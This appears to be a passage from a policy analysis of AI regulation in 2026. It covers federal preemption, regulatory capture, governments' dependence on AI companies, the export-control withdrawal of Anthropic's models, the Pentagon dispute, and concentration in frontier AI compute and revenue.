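Democrats will control both chambers from January but will still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Trump can argue that his accord with the companies makes a law unnecessary. That argument may get stronger because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

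Without preemption, the industry also has much less reason to support a federal law, because companies would have to obey it on top of state laws such as California's. But if Congress overrides state laws, safety groups and many Democrats will object. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and for states to keep the right to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A federal standard strict enough to satisfy these groups might persuade them to give up some state powers, but most of the industry's donors have been spending money to prevent that kind of standard.

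Even companies that ask for regulation may prefer a mild version. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic might have been aiming for a bill that could pass, but a weak law can delay a better one because Congress rarely returns to a subject it has just dealt with.

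### One set of rules or fifty

Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI companies argue fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. A developer sells much the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state were California, its legislators would be making policy for about 300 million Americans who cannot vote for them. A start-up with twenty employees can't hire lawyers to follow every state's rules, as large companies can. Many of AI's dangers concern national security, where the federal government has expertise and classified information that states lack.

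These are good reasons to want a national standard, but weaker reasons to stop the states before one exists, because Congress might never write it. TechNet told California in 2024 to wait for federal standards, and about five months later Trump revoked the executive order behind those standards. A national standard could also be weaker than the state laws it replaced, as the ARI letter warned.

The existing frontier laws are also less of a patchwork than the argument implies. After Hochul's changes, New York's law is similar enough to California's that a developer can do most of the compliance work once. Differences between states would be a bigger problem for laws on uses such as hiring or insurance, where states may define discrimination differently, but the June 2026 draft would have left those laws in place.

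State AI laws could diverge further. When California's new legislative session opened in December 2026, lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself. Newsweek reported that some of these could conflict with the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between states to persist despite the Democrats' victory, though the new Congress could also produce a federal standard. If California and New York require different tests, companies will have a stronger complaint than they do now.

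Competition with China is a much stronger argument against licensing and pauses than against the disclosure laws that the industry has been trying to override. Publishing a safety plan will not put an American company behind a Chinese one, but holding back a finished model for a year might, unless Chinese developers faced a similar limit.

### Who gains from a safety rule

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep competitors out by law, which no company can do for itself. The companies in an industry are few and each gains a lot from such a rule, so they organise to get it. Consumers lose more in total, but each loses too little to fight back. This form of regulatory capture produces strict rules, at least for newcomers.

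Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory to AI. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he would rather have courts apply old, general principles such as liability for negligence. That would avoid writing the leading companies' preferences into a new statute. But courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

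In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. In September 2026, Sacks suggested that safety researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had accused Anthropic itself of acting irresponsibly, so his resignation would have been an unlikely way to promote the company.

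SB 1047 is a useful test of Stigler's version of capture. If the bill had protected the leaders, they should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Musk's xAI, then a newcomer trying to catch up, supported it. Anthropic came to favor it only after it became weaker. Companies can misjudge their own interests, but if the bill would have shut out rivals, at least one of its three largest opponents would probably have noticed.

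Companies can also capture policy by keeping it weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried most about capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. But they fit what happened to the RAISE Act, which leading AI companies praised after it lost the power to block releases.

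#### What a threshold does

The complaint about start-ups depends on compliance costs that do not grow with a company's size. Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. Without any exemption, Sacks would have a strong case.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put most of their duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The next table adds a company just over that threshold and shows two versions of a national patchwork. In one, fifty states write completely different laws that each cost $5 million to follow. In the other, the other states copy the first state's law, and each additional law costs $100,000 in paperwork.

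| Annual revenue | One law, no threshold | One law, $500 million threshold | Fifty different laws, same threshold | Fifty similar laws, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The threshold exempts small companies, however many states pass laws. A true patchwork of conflicting laws would hurt medium-sized challengers most, because they are big enough for the laws to apply but far smaller than the leaders. But when states pass similar laws, these companies avoid most of that burden too. The industry's best argument for preemption therefore applies only to a few growing companies, and only if states' laws become much more different than they are now.

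The numbers are invented, and the real costs of a strict law could be much higher. The zeros are also slightly too low, because SB 53 still places a few duties on smaller companies that train frontier models. A threshold also can't prevent indirect costs. Start-ups that build on other companies' models feared that SB 1047 would make Meta stop releasing open-weight models. The Assembly committee answered that the shutdown duty applied only to copies that a developer still controlled, but that would not have removed Meta's worries about being sued.

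Exempting small companies reduces safety. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a very dangerous model before it had sold anything. SB 1047 would have covered that company because its threshold depended on training costs, while most of SB 53 would not apply to it. For a company with $50 million in revenue that spends $200 million on training, the $5 million is 10% of revenue but only 2.5% of the training bill, which seems affordable for any company that can pay for the training.

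Low fines weaken these laws more than the exemptions do. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion. A company that skipped $5 million of compliance work and received one maximum fine would still save $4 million. The fine alone therefore gives it no reason to comply, though repeated violations would cost more, and bad publicity more still.

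Of the bills pending in Congress, MONITOR is the most exposed to the regulatory capture Stigler described, because it would set up a licensing system. Established companies would learn how to get approval and might hire the officials who grant it. The danger from AI might still justify licensing, but the risk of capture makes the test standards, the deadlines for decisions and the treatment of newcomers as important as the licence itself.

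#### Donors behind the safety movement

Sacks and other critics also point out that wealthy technology donors finance much of the campaign for AI rules. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for technology specialists to work in congressional offices. The Future of Life Institute received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

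Lending expert staff to sympathetic legislators is a form of donor influence, close to what Hall and Deardorff described as a subsidy to allies, and it would be inconsistent to worry about it only when opponents of regulation do it. Some of the donors have also had financial ties to the field. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, though Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit.

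How these donors would profit from the rules they support is less obvious. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on Anthropic as well as other AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents called them a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten. Donors who don't profit can still be wrong or give their own fears too much weight in public policy.

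The AI Now Institute, which favours stricter regulation, objects instead that philanthropists' interest in catastrophic risk drew officials' attention away from harms that AI was already causing. It argues that this interest also brought government closer to the industry, because much of the resulting safety work was voluntary and relied on companies' expertise. This is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei's experts described, but by philanthropists as well as companies. The objection applies less to the newest bills. The SAFE AI Act would replace voluntary testing with government evaluators and make developers pay for harm to other people, and a company could not fulfil either duty by publishing a plan.

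## Why governments depend on AI companies, and when they restrain them

A government may regulate AI companies lightly even if they have never given its leaders money, because it needs their investment, their products or the economic growth they bring. Political scientists call the influence that comes from this dependence structural power. It could explain weak AI rules without donations, since a politician who protects the industry may be thinking of the economy rather than of donors.

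### Business's privileged position

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of why governments depend on business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to employ. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government cannot order a company to invest. It has to attract investment, for example with lower taxes or lighter rules. Officials therefore treat the needs of business as part of their own job. No other interest group can count on this, and Lindblom called it the "privileged position" of business.

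In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom argued that the penalty for upsetting business is automatic. If a rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, whether or not they mean to influence anyone. Officials who foresee the drop in investment may never propose the rule. The threats in Chamon and Kaplan's model of campaign money are just as hard to see, but they require a donor who has the money and is willing to spend it.

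The theory does not easily explain why business ever loses. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies often lost around 1970, when Congress passed strict laws on pollution and workplace safety. He argued that they lost because voters took prosperity for granted at the time. Business regained its influence when growth faltered later in the decade.

A government's leverage over a company also depends on whether the company can leave. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the 2008 bank rescues in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). HSBC could refuse the British government's money because it earned most of its revenue abroad. Large American banks depended on their home market and would face the same regulators for years, so even the healthy ones accepted Washington's terms. By this reasoning, the US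 government has strong leverage over its AI companies because they rely on American investors, customers and chip designers, while a smaller country has less.

### What the United States stands to lose

Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. That equals about 2% of US economic output, although they will spend some of it abroad. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. The share is smaller after subtracting imported chips and servers, which add to other countries' output.

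A government might worry about even a mild slowdown in AI investment because the investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Suppose AI investment equals 2% of output and rises by 40% in a year. The increase adds 0.8 percentage points to growth (2% × 40%), which is two-fifths of the total in an economy growing at 2%. If half the equipment is imported, the contribution falls to 0.4 points. If companies spend the same amount the following year, they add nothing to growth, so a rule that held spending steady would hurt the growth figures.

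Many voters also have savings in AI shares. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of S&P 500 returns since ChatGPT's launch. On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction, though they also had doubts about financing and profits. This looks like Lindblom's automatic penalty, but within four weeks legislators had published the three strictest federal proposals on frontier AI.

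Federal contracts create a different kind of dependence, because the government can find the companies' products hard to replace. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are small sums for these companies. The AI Now Institute argues that exclusive procurement and land deals keep power with a few companies, and that officials justify them by pointing to global competition. When Trump fell out with Elon Musk in June 2025, he threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. The government's reliance on SpaceX seems to have protected Musk more than his donations did.

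Competition with China strengthens the companies' position, because officials can present each American model as a national asset. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. But the same rivalry can also justify restraining the companies, because a model that is good at breaking into computer systems becomes a danger to the United States if Chinese intelligence can use it.

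### Europe and Britain, where campaign gifts are smaller

European politicians need less campaign money than American politicians do. France bans companies from giving to political parties and limits individuals to €7,500 a year. Britain does not cap donations, but it limits each party's spending in a general election to about £34 million ($45 million), roughly a tenth of the $474 million that Musk put into the 2026 midterms. If campaign donations were the main cause of weak AI rules, Britain and the European Union should have stricter rules than the United States.

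The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places special duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, far more than the $1 million per violation allowed under California's SB 53.

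Companies nevertheless fought the act with some success. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation. The French AI company Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had recently been France's digital minister. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the act.

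That November, the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products would wait until August 2028. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not change the dates for the duties on developers of the most capable models, so it was a bigger concession to businesses that use AI than to those developers.

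Lobbying can make up for small campaign donations. The advocacy groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, though this covered all digital policy, not just AI. Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. An American donor could therefore affect European law through Washington, so Europe is a poor example of politics without the donors' money.

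#### Britain's missing law

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but had not done so by December 2026. In the meantime it sought their investment. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain.

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Structural power would explain this order, because a country that regulates alone risks losing investment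 to its neighbours. A common rule would remove that risk, but waiting for one also gives the government a convenient reason to delay its own bill.

Donors also have some influence on British policy. Larry Ellison of Oracle has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute, according to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports that the *New Statesman* published in September 2025. The institute, which advises governments around the world, has urged Britain to adopt AI quickly and to join up its health records, a field in which Oracle sells software. The institute maintains that it is independent of its funders, and Blair, a former prime minister, was enthusiastic about technology long before Ellison's largest gifts. Even so, funding on this scale can pay for many researchers to draft policy for busy ministers.

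In *Our governments have sold AI out to Big Tech* (2025), Alexandra Ebert, an executive at a smaller AI company, offers another explanation, which does not depend on donations. She argues that American, British and European leaders do not understand the technology and have adopted the largest companies' vision because it is simple and exciting. Her company would gain if governments spent more on smaller AI businesses.

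Britain's experience suggests that regulation can be weak without large campaign donations. Britain has no frontier AI law, while California and New York do. Neither Britain nor the EU has American-style election spending, so something else must explain the difference between their rules. Donors' money could still weaken federal rules in the United States, even if other pressures are enough to weaken rules in Britain.

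### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The Trump administration has sometimes restrained the companies it depends on. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company first gave it only to selected users. Officials then drafted an executive order on testing such models before release. Trump was about to sign it in late May, with AI executives invited to watch, but he called off the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

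The President signed an almost identical order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The new order cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a role. These changes were a small gain for the group of billionaires who had talked the President out of the first version.

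The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told security agencies to set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then volunteer to share those models with the government before giving them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

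Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable, which Anthropic had released to the public, had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards. An American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass those safeguards, or "jailbreak" the model. The company was apparently Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had already refused officials' request to pause the models.

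The department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. As Transformer argued, officials probably knew this would happen and used export law to take the models off the market.

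This stretched export control law beyond its previous uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009, the department had also advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. In its letter, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia but applied it to foreigners from every country. A customer of Anthropic sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

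On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent. The government approved a wide release on July 8.

Anthropic got both models back on July 1, after 19 days. It promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign staff to work on officials' concerns, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like a company whose products the government could switch off. A company in that position needs the government's cooperation, even though the government also depends on AI companies.

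Conner, writing for Lawfare in October, called the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice without a law behind it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly regard a government request as voluntary. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what those models must do to pass.

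Conner's label describes what happened in June better than it describes the law. A legal scholar argued in Just Security that courts would quickly stop a licensing system that had no basis in statute. But a company that loses its best product for weeks may give in before a court rules. Whatever their justification, officials blocked release, a more severe restraint than any state had managed to put into its frontier AI law.

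### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June restrictions came during a longer dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded access to them "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable to kill people without human control.

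The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile unless the Pentagon badly wanted Claude and resented Anthropic's conditions.

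Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump called its staff "leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon nevertheless gave itself six months to phase Claude out. Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI agreed to the "any lawful use" wording, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. OpenAI later admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further limits on surveillance.

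By April the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing other ways to work with the company. This supports the structural account, because even a president who had publicly banned Anthropic found it hard to do without its best model.

Courts have disagreed about the government's motive. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She found no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and she overturned Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

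A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second supply chain designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. In a two-to-one decision, the judges rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that a heavily restricted model might fail during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

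### Security or favouritism

The events of 2026 have two main explanations. Security officials may have acted on real dangers without regard to donors, or the President and his appointees may use their discretion to reward friends and punish critics. The table compares each company's gifts with how the administration treated it.

| Company | Known gifts to Trump's causes | Treatment by the administration in 2026 |
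|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Supply chain designations, a ban across the government, and the forced withdrawal of two models for 19 days |
| OpenAI | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman; $1 million from Altman; $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Altman | A new Pentagon deal, and 12 days of limited release for GPT-5.6 before approval |
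| xAI | About $290 million from Musk for Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and $5 million in 2025 | No public ban or forced withdrawal |
| Google | $1 million to the inauguration; $22 million for the ballroom in a legal settlement | No public ban or forced withdrawal |
| Meta | $1 million to the inauguration; an unpublished sum for the ballroom | No public ban or forced withdrawal |

Anthropic, the only company that gave nothing, received the worst treatment. Amodei attributed this partly to donations in a memo to staff, which leaked in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater* quotes him as saying that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and Brockman had "donated a lot". He also blamed Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its refusal to praise Trump. Amodei had just lost a major customer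 to a rival when he wrote the memo, and he later apologised for its tone.

At least one OpenAI executive saw the gifts as useful proof of loyalty. When the Trump supporter Katie Miller attacked the company as "Woke AI" for hiring a prominent Democrat, its marketing chief replied that the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to woke AI accusations*. This doesn't show that any official treated OpenAI better because of the money.

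The table is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If officials had picked one of the five companies at random, they would have had a one-in-five chance of picking Anthropic, the only non-donor. Anthropic was also the only one of the five known to have fought the Pentagon over these two restrictions, and its models were the first to alarm officials. Because Anthropic differed from the other companies in all three ways, the table cannot show which differences mattered.

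Anthropic's refusal and its criticism explain the timing of its break with the Pentagon better than its lack of gifts to Trump does. Anthropic was a non-donor throughout, yet in July 2025 Trump's Pentagon awarded it an agreement for up to $200 million. The relationship broke down only when they disagreed about the contract. Even after the ban, on the morning of March 4, the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Amodei's memo became public that day, and by March 6 Michael had announced that negotiations were over. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the leak. Lin's ruling likewise concerned punishment for speech, which is a serious abuse but different from selling favours.

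The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 come closest to a fair comparison, because officials worried about the same danger in both models within the same month. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the delay of GPT-5.6 to show that the government had not singled Anthropic out. OpenAI's donors did not prevent this delay. OpenAI was treated more mildly, but its cooperation explains that at least as well as its donors' $25 million does. It had agreed to the government's request before launching, while Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model already on sale.

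Nvidia's experience is also mixed evidence of donor influence. The company gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but in April 2025 the administration restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. Trump reversed the decision that summer after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person, and the government asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Huang's access may have helped, but so may Nvidia's importance to the stock market and the prospect of a payment.

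The secrecy leaves room for suspicion. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action against Anthropic and were not legally required to. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded officials to lift the controls. Even Conner, a strong critic, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials may also have had a real security concern but treated Anthropic more harshly because the President disliked it.

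Discretion is risky even if officials used it honestly in June. Conner describes how a president could secretly give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving a rival's. The free-market James Madison Institute also fears that a White House able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including over its models' outputs. This power also gives companies a new reason to donate. A company that cannot know the conditions for approval may see a donation to the President's causes as an inexpensive precaution, even if no official has asked for one.

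Some donors have experienced these disadvantages themselves. In the 2024 podcast quoted by Techdirt, Horowitz argued that governments should regulate AI only after problems appeared. When a serious problem appeared in 2026, the government responded without published tests or a settled procedure. Constantin reported that the executives who called this response worse than anything Biden had proposed now want a formal framework. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in 2025 would have given officials regular test results, and perhaps let them raise their concerns about Fable before the public was using it, although it would not have set criteria for blocking a model.

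## Why frontier AI may be left to a few companies

When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it turned within hours to OpenAI, one of the few companies that could replace Anthropic. A government with twenty such suppliers would have less reason to fear losing any one of them. Several economic forces keep the number of suppliers small.

### What keeps newcomers out

A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and then pays to run the model for each user. The average cost per user is

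A = F / N + c

where F is the fixed cost of building the model, N is the number of users, and c is the cost of serving one of them.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build. The company must recover $100 per user if it has 10 million users, but only $1 per user if it has 1 billion. The table adds two possible costs of serving a user.

| Users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost if serving a user costs $20 | Average cost if serving a user costs $200 |
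|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $120 | $300 |
| 100 million | $10 | $30 | $210 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $21 | $201 |

If serving a user costs $20, the smallest company's average cost is almost six times the largest company's, and it cannot match the largest company's price without losing money. If serving a user costs $200, the smallest company's average cost is only about 50% higher. AI agents that work for hours need far more computing than short chats do, so size may matter less as companies sell more agents. But models go out of date within months, so developers have to keep paying the fixed cost. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and about half for serving users.

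Chips and electricity are scarce as well as expensive. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Developers book capacity years ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Few newcomers could persuade a supplier to sign such a contract. They can rent chips for shorter periods, but hourly prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

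Competition for skilled researchers also favours rich companies. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay to join Meta. But researchers who leave a company take their knowledge with them, which helps to create rivals if those rivals can raise the money for chips. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

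A company with many users can see where its models fail and use that information to improve them. This advantage is probably greatest for tasks with no obvious right answer, because in mathematics or coding a developer can generate its own practice problems and check the results automatically.

Established companies also control many of the products where people come across AI. Google can put its models into its search engine and Android phones, and its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Anthropic has no such products and relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its revenue. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app, but still let it pay for prominent placement.

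*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that people like to use one assistant for everything, so a small company may struggle to reach customers even if it has the best legal or medical model.

Finally, AI can speed up its maker's own research. The other forces make it expensive to enter the market, but this one could let the leading company get further ahead even of rivals already in the market.

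### How concentrated the industry was in 2026

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add the results. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 to 3,400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market.

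#### Computing capacity

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it. It gave the estimates in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
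| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

These shares give an index of about 2,220. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so most of the figure comes from counting only five. Together, the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other uses such as choosing which posts people see on social media. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the time. As shares of that total, the five companies would add only about 330 points to a worldwide index.

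OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing could rise quickly. In what it calls a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% and expand a third faster than everyone else each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their computing every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually from about $1 trillion, which seems impossible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

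Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on renting computing power from a few companies, some of which compete with them. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

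#### Revenue

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's were running at $50 billion, rather than the widely reported $70 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

Much of the gap between the two companies comes from accounting. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, so it is better for comparing the two. However, it came from information OpenAI gave investors.

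*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. These totals mix the two accounting methods, but the growth is too large for the difference in methods to explain. Google and Meta do not publish comparable figures for their AI models, so nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index from revenue.

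#### Venture funding

The consulting firm KPMG (2026) counted a record $330.9 billion of venture capital investment worldwide in the first quarter. OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30.6 billion) and xAI ($20 billion) raised 52% of it. In the second quarter, the ten largest deals made up $105 billion of the $227.4 billion total, according to KPMG. The total fell again in the third quarter, to $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

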